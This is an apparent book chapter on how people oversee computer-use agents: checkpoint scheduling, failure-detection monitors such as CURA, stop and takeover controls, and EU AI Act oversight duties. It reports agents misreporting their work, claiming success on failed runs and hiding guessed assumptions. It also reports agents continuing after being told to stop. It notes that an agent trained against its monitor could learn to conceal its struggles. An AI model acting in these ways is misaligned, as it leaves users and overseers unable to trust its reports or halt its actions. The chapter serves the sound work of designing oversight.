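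That last result is uncomfortable, because at 70% the agent would buy a non-refundable ticket without asking just because the buyer was busy. Delaying the question would often be better. Horvitz found that people reading longer emails wanted more time before an offer of help, so LookOut waited longer when the email was longer. A booking agent could hold the slot in the basket, if the museum allows it, and ask when the meeting ends.

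The rule handles one decision at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps, so the value of a check at step 5 depends partly on when the next check will come.

### A model of checking and redoing

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to whole runs. Its model assumes that checking an agent's work involves up to four stages. The person first confirms whether the current result is right. If it isn't, she diagnoses the problem by looking through the steps since the last check until she finds the first wrong one. She then corrects the agent by telling it what to change, and the agent redoes the work from that step.

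The model needs these quantities, which can vary from step to step:

- p(i) is the probability that the agent gets step i right, provided that all the earlier steps were right.
- C is the time the person takes to confirm a result.
- D is the time she takes to inspect one step during diagnosis.
- K is the time she takes to explain a correction.
- R is the time the agent takes to redo one step.

T[i,j] is the expected time needed to finish the task if the person has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. V(i) is the lowest value of T[i,j] for any choice of j, so it is the expected time left under the best schedule. With the same times for every step, the recursion is:

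T[i,j] = C + P(i,j) × V(j) + sum over m from i+1 to j of F(i,m) × [(m − i) × D + K + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

P(i,j) is the probability that steps i+1 to j are all correct, which is the product of their success probabilities. F(i,m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one.

The person always spends C on the check. If the work is right, she has V(j) left. If step m is the first wrong one, she inspects every step from i+1 to m, explains the correction and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j. The last step known to be right is then m − 1, so V(m − 1) is left. The agent's first attempt at each step doesn't appear in the formula because it takes the same time under every schedule.

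A program solves this backwards from the end of the task, where the last checkpoint has to be and V is zero. It finds the best next checkpoint for someone who has verified everything except the last step, then everything except the last two, and so on back to the start, using the values of V it has already found. It stores the best next checkpoint for every starting point, so after an error it can look up a new schedule without recalculating, unless the agent's plan has changed.

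### Two steps, worked through

Suppose a task has two steps, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. The example omits correction time, which doesn't affect the choice because the expected number of corrections is the same under both schedules.

Start near the end, with step 1 verified and a success probability of 0.8 for each step. The person spends one unit confirming step 2. There is a 0.2 chance that it is wrong, in which case she spends one unit on diagnosis and one on the redo, and is then in the same position as before:

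V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75

If she checks after each step, she goes through this twice, which takes 2 × 1.75 = 3.50 units.

If she checks only at the end, there are three possibilities. Both steps are right with probability 0.64, and she needs only the one unit for confirming. Step 1 is wrong with probability 0.2, which costs one unit of diagnosis and two of redoing, and puts her back at the start. Step 1 is right and step 2 wrong with probability 0.16, which costs two units of diagnosis and one of redoing, and leaves V(1). If E is the expected total:

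E = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75) = 2.36 + 0.2E, so E = 2.36 / 0.8 = 2.95

A single check at the end is quicker. If each step succeeds only half the time, the order reverses:

V(1) = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 4, and checking each step takes 8.0

E = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 4) = 4.25 + 0.5E, so E = 8.5

The two schedules take equally long when the success probability is about 0.62.

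These totals assume that the person keeps to the same schedule after an error. The full recursion allows for her switching to the better one, which reduces the slower option's total to 3.39 units at 0.8 and 8.25 at 0.5, but it is still the slower option in both cases.

In a simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the model placed a checkpoint after nearly every step when the success probability was 0.70 or lower. The number of checkpoints fell rapidly above 0.80, and only the final one was left at 0.99. When steps 6 to 9 were less reliable than the rest, the model placed checkpoints closer together there. Checkpoints were farther apart when confirming took longer, but they would be closer together if diagnosing errors or redoing work took longer.

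### How people looked for errors

The four stages come from a study in which eight people each did five tasks with existing agents. The tasks included booking a hotel, filling a grocery basket and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

People moved from confirming to diagnosing in 35 of the 40 trials and went on to correct the agent in 33. They usually skimmed the whole record, then went through it from the beginning. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its screen. In one travel task, the log recorded a click on July 4 while the screenshot showed July 9. Someone who checked only the log would have approved the wrong date.

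Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said the option to take control at any time didn't help much, because they still didn't know when to look. One said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules with a simulated agent, so that they could set the length of each run and where errors would occur. Forty-eight people from a university monitored a shopping task with 8 steps, an image-editing task with 12 and a cooking game with 16. They monitored each kind of task twice with different content, once with the model's checkpoints and once with only a final check.

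The model's checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. They also spent less time on diagnosis and waited less for the agent to redo work.

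Intermediate checks saved more time the earlier the error came. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

The savings would probably be smaller in everyday use, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed for the three tasks, roughly a third of runs would contain no error, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs.

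The experiment also compared the model only with a single check at the end. In a separate simulation, the researchers placed checks at random and varied their number. The best random schedules performed almost as well as the model's. For tasks like these, in which every step was equally reliable, having a sensible number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions. A developer could get much of the benefit by adding a check every few steps.

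### When checking doesn't reveal the error

The model's weakest assumption is that a person who checks always recognises an error. In the study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in five of the 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as wrong, because the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, all rounds of the cooking game, people saw that the result was odd but didn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to fix it later. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed silent defects far more often than this.

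Suppose the person in the two-step example checks at the end and recognises only 60% of errors. With a success probability of 0.8 at each step, 36% of first attempts contain an error, and she accepts 40% of those. About 14% of first attempts therefore end with a wrong result that she believes is right. Each of these takes one unit of time, so in a model that measures only time, a missed error counts the same as a success.

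If the person misses an error at an intermediate checkpoint, the model still treats everything before that point as correct. When the final page looks wrong, the person searches only the later steps and can't find the error.

Missed errors could also distort the schedule over time. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the success probabilities from benchmarks and updating them as the agent works. A program might start as if it had recorded eight successes and two failures, an estimate of 80%. After the user accepts ten more steps, the estimate rises to 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the program asks her to check less often. If she missed errors in some of those steps, the program has counted failures as successes and will ask her to check less often than it should.

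Other assumptions in the model could lead to too many checks. One is that every step after a mistake is wrong until someone intervenes, although agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back. Another is that people search from the beginning, but two experienced players of the cooking game went straight to the steps where mistakes were likely. In two trials with invoices, people avoided the redo by downloading the spreadsheet and fixing it themselves.

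The model also counts only time. If an agent buys non-refundable museum tickets for the wrong day, redoing the step won't recover the money. Zhou and colleagues propose adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring a checkpoint before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems.

### Predicting when the user will step in

Another approach is to learn from when people intervene. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected CowCorpus, a set of 400 records of people working with a browser agent. Twenty people each did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own choice. The agent showed each action before carrying it out, and users could pause it or act themselves at any time.

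People intervened to correct mistakes, break loops and handle things the agent had trouble with, such as drop-down menus. They also intervened because they had discovered a preference. Someone who had asked for toothpaste might not think to name a brand until the agent was about to choose one they didn't want. Deciding when to ask for a check based only on the agent's reliability wouldn't account for such preferences.

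The researchers grouped the participants by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by whether they gave control back:

- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Takeover users intervened seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users intervened selectively and earlier, and consistently gave control back.

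The analysis produced four groups because the researchers set that number in advance, and 20 people is a small sample for finding types of user. But the differences are large enough to suggest that one schedule won't suit everyone.

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. They tested the models on 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

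| Method | Interventions predicted | Needless questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 of 37 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Always ask | 37 of 37 | 214 | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without extra training | 16 of 37 | 59 | 68.1% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 of 37 | 8 | 85.3% |

The trained model was exactly as accurate as a program that never asks. It found only eight of the 37 interventions, though half of its questions came at the right step, compared with about one in five of Gemini's. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points is over untrained versions of the models, which were right on only 23.9% and 18.3% of steps. Newer models may predict better than these, which date from 2024 and 2025.

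Four of the original 20 participants came back to try an agent that asked only when the predictor expected an intervention, and they nevertheless liked it. Their ratings were 26.5% higher on average than those they had given the earlier agent, and they gave it 5.75 out of 7 for not interrupting them unnecessarily. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, and they had already had a whole session to get used to the agent, which may have raised their ratings. The ratings also measure only opinions, not whether the agent's questions helped people catch more errors.

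A more basic problem is that people don't always intervene when they should. The researchers left hands-off users out of the training data because their records contained no interventions to predict. A system trained on such a user's behaviour would learn never to ask her, even if her agent made as many mistakes as anyone else's. Predicting interventions is therefore a better way to tell when a user will welcome a question than when the agent is wrong.

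### Alarms from the run itself

Scheduled checks lose much of their value on short tasks as agents improve. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that completed 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks in full, taking about 19 actions per task. If mistakes were equally likely at every action, the agent would need to get about 98.9% of its actions right to complete that many tasks. At that accuracy, the 16-step simulation by Zhou and colleagues leaves only the final check. On a 250-step task, however, the same agent would finish without a mistake only about 6% of the time, so checks along the way would be worthwhile again.

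The final check can't rely on the agent's own report. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, and it never used the command for declaring failure. Yet its written reasoning during failed runs included remarks such as "Wait, I've been going in circles."

CURA is a program that monitors the run for such signs and raises an alarm while the agent is still working. It reads the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, but doesn't need access to the inside of the model. At each step it combines six measurements, including how much text the agent writes, how often it mentions changing its approach, and whether it keeps returning to the same screens. The result is a score S, which is higher when the step looks less like a step from a successful run. CURA accumulates the scores in a running total:

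W(now) = max(0, W(before) + S − 0.5)

One odd step has little effect because the ordinary steps after it bring the total back down, but a long run of bad steps pushes the total up. For example, if the alarm threshold were about 17, steps scoring 2.5 each would add 2 at a time, and the ninth would trigger the alarm.

The operator chooses the highest acceptable false alarm rate, meaning the share of successful runs that CURA flags. The program then uses only successful runs to set a threshold that keeps the true rate within this limit with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold, and it doesn't cover how many failures CURA will detect.

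| False-alarm limit | Successful runs flagged | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

In a stricter test that used separate runs to build, set and test the alarm, CURA detected 24% of failures at the 5% limit, and 41% and 56% at the two higher limits. A simple alarm based on the amount of text detected slightly more failures at the 5% limit (27%) but fewer at the higher limits (34% and 38%).

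At 15 seconds per step, 31 steps would give the user nearly eight minutes to respond. But that is the time from the alarm to the end of the run, and the agent may do the damage sooner, so the alarm doesn't help the museum buyer if the agent has already paid.

CURA is best at detecting failures in which the agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% limit, it detected 61% of failures in tasks involving several programs, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks. Many of the missed runs were short and looked normal. If an agent confidently picks the wrong Saturday, it has no reason to repeat itself or change its approach, so the alarm probably wouldn't go off. CURA also can't detect a plan that starts from a false belief and proceeds smoothly.

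### What false alarms cost

At the 10% limit, the rates in the table correspond to alarms in 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones, so about 61% of the alarms were real. At the 20% limit, 43 alarms were real and 46 were false, which lowers the share of real alarms to about 48%.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as agents become more reliable. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time instead of 20%, and CURA's detection and false-alarm rates at the 10% limit stay the same. In 1,000 runs, the alarm would detect about 21 of the 50 failures and wrongly flag about 63 of the 950 successes. Only one alarm in four would be real, and a user who had answered three false ones in a row might reasonably ignore the next. Keeping alarms credible on a more reliable agent requires a stricter limit, so the alarm would miss more of the agent's failures.

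The absence of an alarm can also mislead people. At the 10% limit, 312 runs triggered no alarm, and 41 of them (13%) failed, compared with 20% of all runs. A user who skipped the final check whenever there was no alarm would accept a wrong result in about one in eight of those runs.

Kumar and colleagues sent the alarms to a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 5, which could give the agent a short correction or make it plan again. When they reran 70 failed tasks, alarms triggered the stronger model 38 times, and 23 of the tasks succeeded. Using the stronger model as the planner for all 70 tasks also led to 23 successes. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

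False alarms did harm even here. Of the 46 successful tasks that CURA had wrongly flagged at the 20% limit, only 38 succeeded again when rerun, though ordinary variation may explain some of the eight failures. Stopping the agent at every alarm was worse. In a calculation with about 10% false alarms, it saved 27% of the steps but lowered the share of tasks completed in full from 80.3% to 72.3%.

Nobody has yet tested these alarms with people. False alarms would probably disrupt a person more than a model, because she has to return to the task each time. But she could also settle questions about her own preferences, which the stronger model could only infer.

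Changing the agent can also invalidate the threshold. When the researchers applied the same alarm to runs planned by the stronger model, the false-alarm rate tripled. A company that updates its agent every few weeks would have to collect new successful runs and reset the threshold each time. An agent trained to avoid triggering the alarm could learn to keep its runs short and stop mentioning its difficulties, so the researchers advise never training an agent against its own monitor.

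### Matching the alert to the evidence

An alert doesn't have to interrupt the user. Users could set LookOut to put a red mark on its icon instead of acting, and then look when they liked. A computer-use agent could similarly have two levels of alert. The strict 5% threshold could trigger a message to the user's phone, while the looser 20% threshold could just change the colour of the task in their list.

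On the 361 tasks, this would have produced 27 phone messages, 20 of them about real failures. Another 62 tasks would have changed colour, including 23 failures. The user could check those when she had time, and ignoring the false alarms would do no harm. Whether people would check them is untested.

The message should also give the reason for the alarm. Kumar and colleagues found that CURA could detect that a run was going badly but could not reliably identify the type of failure. It could still report the signs it had measured, such as repeated visits to the same page. This would help the user diagnose the problem faster by showing them where to start.

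Predictions of what the user wants are most useful for choices that the agent could make either way. If she has overruled the agent's choice of seats before, it makes sense for the agent to ask her before choosing seats again. Because these predictions still miss most interventions, she also needs to be able to step in without waiting to be asked.

For the museum booking, a simple schedule of checks is probably enough. The task is short, most of the steps are easy to redo until the agent pays, and the most serious mistake is likely to be one that goes unnoticed. One fixed check just before payment, showing the date in the basket beside the date she asked for, would let her catch a wrong date, the error an alarm is least likely to detect. An expense claim that takes hours can go wrong in more places, so it would benefit from a check after each main part, with an alarm in case the agent gets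 stuck between checks.

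## Stopping, taking over and undoing

A fixed check before payment protects the museum buyer because the agent waits for her. If she spots a mistake at any other point, the agent is still working, so she has to stop it before the mistake does harm. Whether she can stop it in time depends on how long the mistake is visible before it takes effect, which is hard to judge from the agent's overall speed.

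### The time budget for an intervention

To intervene, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and operate a control. She succeeds only if:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time from the first visible sign to the harmful effect

The right-hand side is her time budget. The table applies this to two mistakes, with invented times. In the first, the agent picks Sunday instead of Saturday, then takes eight more steps of 15 seconds each on the booking form before it pays. In the second, it clicks a "Continue" button that charges the buyer's saved card at once.

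| | Wrong date in a slow form | Click that pays at once |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| Understand | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Decide | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Act | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| **Time needed** | **40 seconds** | **6 seconds** |
| **Time budget** | **120 seconds** | **0.5 seconds** |

With the slow form, the buyer has 80 seconds to spare, so she could be doing something else. Suppose she glances at the agent every two minutes and always spots the wrong date when she looks. She needs 20 seconds after spotting it, so she is in time if she looks within 100 seconds of the mistake, which happens five times out of six.

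She is too late to stop the instant payment even if she never looks away. The agent may have spent 13 seconds choosing that click, but the page didn't change during that time, so she had nothing to react to. If the model took twice as long, she would see the same unchanged page for 26 seconds, followed by the same half-second.

Even a very slow agent can act too fast for a person to stop it. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a test in which OpenAI's agent took two and a half minutes to create one blank page in a design program. If that agent clicked "Delete", the click would take effect immediately. Some agents also send several clicks and keystrokes in one step, as GPT-6 Astra often did in speed tests by Aggarwal and colleagues. Such an agent could choose a date and pay within a couple of seconds.

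The remedy is to delay the effect of the click. A ten-second countdown would give the buyer the six seconds she needs, if she was watching, but highlighting the button for two seconds beforehand would not. An approval prompt removes the time limit. An email program that holds outgoing messages for 30 seconds similarly gives the sender time to cancel after the click.

### Coming back from another activity

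Those six seconds apply only if the buyer is already watching. Research on self-driving cars has measured how long people take to return from another activity when the car asks them to take over. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers who either read a newspaper or monitored the car before a non-urgent request to take control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the simulated speed of 70 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

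Drivers who had been reading were slower to take over, and their times varied more. Times were also substantially longer than in earlier research, which had concentrated on emergencies.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. In one collection of 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, so a car that allows only the average time doesn't give the slower drivers enough. An agent's countdown would have the same problem. If nine users respond in five seconds and the tenth takes a minute, the average is 10.5 seconds, and a 12-second countdown would still end before the tenth user responds.

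The review also distinguishes putting hands back on the wheel from consciously controlling the car. In some studies, the time people needed to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, so differences in takeover time came mainly from the thinking. Someone buying museum tickets through an agent can likewise click "Take over" in a second and still not know which date the agent has chosen or whether it has paid.

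Giving drivers more time generally improved their takeovers, although they also took longer to respond. But too much time could make takeovers worse, partly because a very early request can look like a false alarm. The review proposes predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. Similarly, if an agent asks a question long before it needs the answer, the user may dismiss the question as unimportant.

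The figures in seconds don't transfer to agents. A driver is already at the controls, whereas the buyer may be in another room and may have forgotten what she asked for. These studies also measure takeover time from the moment the car requests a takeover, so they leave out the time a person needs to notice a problem without an alert. That may be the longest part when an agent makes a mistake and doesn't flag it.

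An agent can usually pause partway through a booking form without risk, whereas a car can't stop on a motorway while its driver works out what is happening. The agent should therefore pause first and give the person as much time as she needs, unless waiting would itself cause harm, for example because the shopping basket is about to expire.

### What each control does

The controls differ in what happens to actions the agent has already sent, to its plan, and to any changes the person makes before handing control back. This table gives the usual behaviour, though products vary.

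| Control | Actions already sent | The agent's plan | The person's own changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Still take effect | Stays in place for later | The agent has to look again before resuming |
| Stop | Still take effect, possibly leaving work half done | Should end | Stay as she left them |
| Correction by message | Still take effect unless the agent reverses them | Changes to fit the message | Usually none, because the agent keeps control |
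| Takeover | Still take effect | Waits while she works | The agent may not know about them |
| Undo | Reversed if the service allows it | Stays the same, so the agent may repeat the action | May disappear if undo restores an older version |

If the buyer pauses just after the agent clicks "Pay now", the museum may still charge her card. The display should read something like "Paused. Already clicked 'Pay now', waiting for the museum". Otherwise, she may take over, see an unfinished page and pay again. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists two faults that could cause the same confusion. On an iPhone, a task may look paused after the user approves an action, and the final screenshot is occasionally blank even though the task finished. OpenAI tells users to check the result before they retry.

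Stopping an agent doesn't always end its task either. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes two Stop buttons for Spark, the company's personal agent. The one in the browser's side panel stops Spark from browsing, but Spark then tries to continue the task another way, perhaps with a different tool or a browser on Google's computers. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box. Even shutting the laptop may not end the task, since Spark can finish it in the remote browser. If the user turns Spark off and back on, paused tasks resume automatically.

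Correcting the agent by message lets it keep its progress. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that users could clarify or change a task midway and the agent would continue with the new information. But if the agent keeps working while the buyer types "Saturday, not Sunday", it may complete another step or two before it reads the message, so she should pause it first.

A typed "stop" works only if the model obeys it. The agent that Yan describes kept deleting its user's emails after she told it to stop. A stop button should halt the software that performs the clicks, whatever the model outputs next. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, pressing Escape in any program aborts the current action and returns control to the user. Claude's software intercepts the key press, so malicious instructions on a web page can't use Escape to close a dialog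 box.

### Handing control back

A takeover is useful only if the agent can continue sensibly afterwards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the product took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected the user's passwords. When the user returned control, the agent tried to continue from its earlier state and sometimes had to re-establish the run. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, but hiding the user's actions from an agent to protect privacy still makes it harder for the agent to continue.

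Suppose the buyer takes over to sign in, discovers that Saturday is full, and chooses Sunday. If the agent saw none of this, it still plans to book Saturday. It may treat the Sunday ticket as an error and remove it.

OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps*, the documentation for a small agent product, requires the agent to look again before acting if a window has changed since it last looked. Looking again would reveal the Sunday ticket, but not that the buyer had chosen it. The agent could compare the page before and after the takeover and ask, "The date is now Sunday. Did you change it?" It could compare only the contents of the basket, so it wouldn't need to record her password.

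Undo has to cover the agent's plan as well as its actions. If the user deletes a calendar entry that the agent created, the agent may detect that it is missing and create it again. For actions in Google's office programs, Spark's confirmation links to the relevant program, where the user undoes the action herself. This is easy for one calendar entry but could take hours after a mistake across 300 files, and an email can't be undone once its recipients have read it.

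### Grabbing the mouse

Someone who sees an agent about to do damage will probably reach for the mouse or keyboard before looking for a button. The effect of that input depends on the product.

In OpenWork's mouse-and-keyboard mode, any user input pauses the session, and only the user can resume it. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes a similar safeguard for an agent working on a locked Mac. If the software detects local input, it locks the screen again and does not unlock it automatically again until the user has unlocked it manually.

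Claude treats typing differently when it works in the background. Android Authority (2026) reports that since September it can work while the user does something else, and that if it needs the keyboard, it waits until the user stops typing. This suits someone who is writing a report, but a user who types to interrupt the agent may only delay it, and has to remember to press Escape instead. Someone who uses several agents could easily learn a habit from one that fails to stop another. It would be safer if every product had the same emergency key, which always stopped the agent regardless of how it responds to other mouse and keyboard input.

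### Takeover and supervised modes in browser agents

The Chrome browser has an agent feature called auto browse. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the user can click "Take over task" at any time, do some steps herself and then click "Give back task". The agent may also hand control to her for certain steps, such as completing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. The agent stops when it does this, so a buyer can take as long as she likes to check details such as the date before she pays.

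Google nevertheless calls monitoring the most important protection against the agent's mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with Spark, which can run up to 15 tasks at once. If the buyer looked at 15 tasks in turn for ten seconds each, she would return to the museum booking every 150 seconds. She would catch the wrong date from the earlier example in time in only about two out of three cases, and she would have no time for anything else. Google also warns that a user may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while she is offline.

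Some agents have required the user to watch them on certain websites. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" for this, and OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* says that the agent in the Atlas browser would pause on specific sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching. This can prevent an agent from using a bank's website while the user is away. But software can detect whether a page is in view more easily than whether the user is paying attention, and people who watch for long periods miss things anyway.

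OpenAI has retired Atlas too. The company's newer cloud browser runs in the background and, at launch, couldn't sign in to websites or make payments. It could find an afternoon slot at the museum but not buy the tickets. If a site requires a sign-in or payment, the task stops, and the user may get the page back to review. Blocking payments is less convenient than supervising them, but it doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts.

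In its guidance for Codex, OpenAI still asks users to stay present when the agent changes account, security or payment settings, and to cancel the task if it starts using the wrong window. Using the wrong window is a good warning sign because it is easy to see and often happens several steps before any damage.

### Escalation to a named person

Businesses often run agents with nobody at the screen, so the agents need a way to reach someone. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents, a designated reviewer gets an email with the agent's question, a link to the run and a deadline. She can reply in the email or in a panel that shows the agent's activity. The run stays paused until she answers, and it stops if the deadline passes first.

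Stopping at the deadline is the right default, because no payment can go through if nobody reads the email. The weakness is that a model decides when to send a request. Microsoft warns that the model may not send one when a person would want a pause, and tells customers not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe. The documentation describes the feature as a preview that isn't intended for live business use.

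The request may also reach someone who can't answer it. Microsoft generally sends it to the person who made the agent. If the agent books travel for a whole department, its maker may understand the error message but not know whether a colleague would accept an earlier train. Reviewers also have to judge whether the question is appropriate, since the model may generate requests for sensitive information. Microsoft advises them never to reply with passwords or card details, which the system might store.

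### How often people interrupt

In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, new Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9% (reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent run without approving any actions rose from about 20% to more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

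People who trust an agent more also interrupt it more, possibly because they oversee it differently. When people approve each action, they can refuse a bad one at the prompt and have little need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, they have to step in when they see a problem. The agent also does more between messages, so each turn gives them more to object to.

Anthropic suggests that users build trust gradually, though it says some may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Users who remain after hundreds of sessions may also have differed all along from those who gave up. The figures don't show whether the interruptions were necessary or came in time. An experienced user who interrupts one turn in 11 may be catching mistakes early or changing her mind.

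### Whether agents act on a correction

Interrupting an agent is useful only if the agent then does the right thing. Zou, Miao and colleagues tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) with 165 web tasks, including online shopping and map searches. A simulated user began with a request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. About 60% of the way through each run, the user sent a message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a condition. The website stayed as the agent had left it.

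The next table shows how many of the 165 tasks the agents completed when the message added a requirement. For comparison, the researchers ran the tasks without the message and judged the results against the full request. The counts combine the paper's figures for each outcome.

| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 (13%) | 91 (55%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 (13%) | 73 (44%) |
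| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 (8%) | 63 (38%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 (12%) | 49 (30%) |

The agents clearly used the new information, but even the best one failed 45% of the tasks. Some of those failures may have happened because the tasks themselves were hard, not because the agent handled the interruptions badly. The results can't separate the two causes because the comparison runs never received the full request. A better comparison would give the agent the full request at the start. The models also date from late 2025, and current ones are much better at using computers, so today's agents would probably complete more of the tasks.

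The finding about timing may hold for longer. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. After that, success rates levelled off, and runs that failed with and without the message tended to use more text and often more actions before giving up. At 15 seconds per step, ten actions take two and a half minutes. If the buyer sees no sign of her correction by then, she would probably do better to take over than to send another message.

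The test was also fairly easy. The messages never invalidated the agent's earlier work, so no agent had to cancel an order or restore a deleted file, and the simulated user never told an agent to stop completely. The test therefore didn't measure how reliably agents undo their own actions, which is the more important question once something has gone wrong.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

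The EU's AI Act will make some of these controls a legal requirement. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where appropriate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
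- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An accompanying passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that systems should, where appropriate, help overseers decide if, when and how to intervene. This matters because a stop button shortens only the last part of an intervention and doesn't help overseers understand what has gone wrong.

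Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says these include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system in those fields is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants could well qualify, but one that buys museum tickets almost certainly wouldn't.

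The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act also does not require the museum buyer to supervise her agent. According to a legal talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but private end users do not have to.

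For computer-use agents, the hardest part of Article 14 may be stopping in a "safe state". Suppose a recruitment agent is sending 200 rejection emails when someone notices that it has misread the job requirements. If she stops it after 80, the agent halts immediately, but 80 people have already received a wrongful rejection. To make stopping safe, the developer would have to make the agent hold all 200 emails as drafts until a person released them.

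## Checking the work afterwards

Holding 200 rejection emails as drafts helps only if the person who sends them can tell whether the agent judged the applicants correctly. Anyone who comes back to a finished run has a similar problem, because they missed most of it, the trace is long, and the result usually looks complete.

### An answer with a guess inside it

Suppose a parent asks an agent how much her family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. There are two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and they would go four times a year. With invented prices of $40 for an adult, $30 for the older child, nothing for the toddler and $250 for the family's passes, the sum is:

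saving = 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) − 250 = $190

Now suppose the agent can't find the child's price, guesses $20 and reports a saving of $150. The arithmetic is correct and the figure looks plausible, but every dollar of error in the guessed price changes the saving by four dollars. To check the saving, the parent needs to know which assumptions the agent made.

She also needs to know what the agent failed to look for. The real aquarium has separate prices for Washington residents, which visitors see only if they tick a box. If the agent never ticked it, the trace may contain no sign that those prices exist.

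In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used this task, with the real prices, to study how people review the work of Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

The first study used the hour-long sessions described earlier. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could edit the plan, question the agent and try again.

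The agent's most common error was guessing the youth price, which it did in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and these three wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

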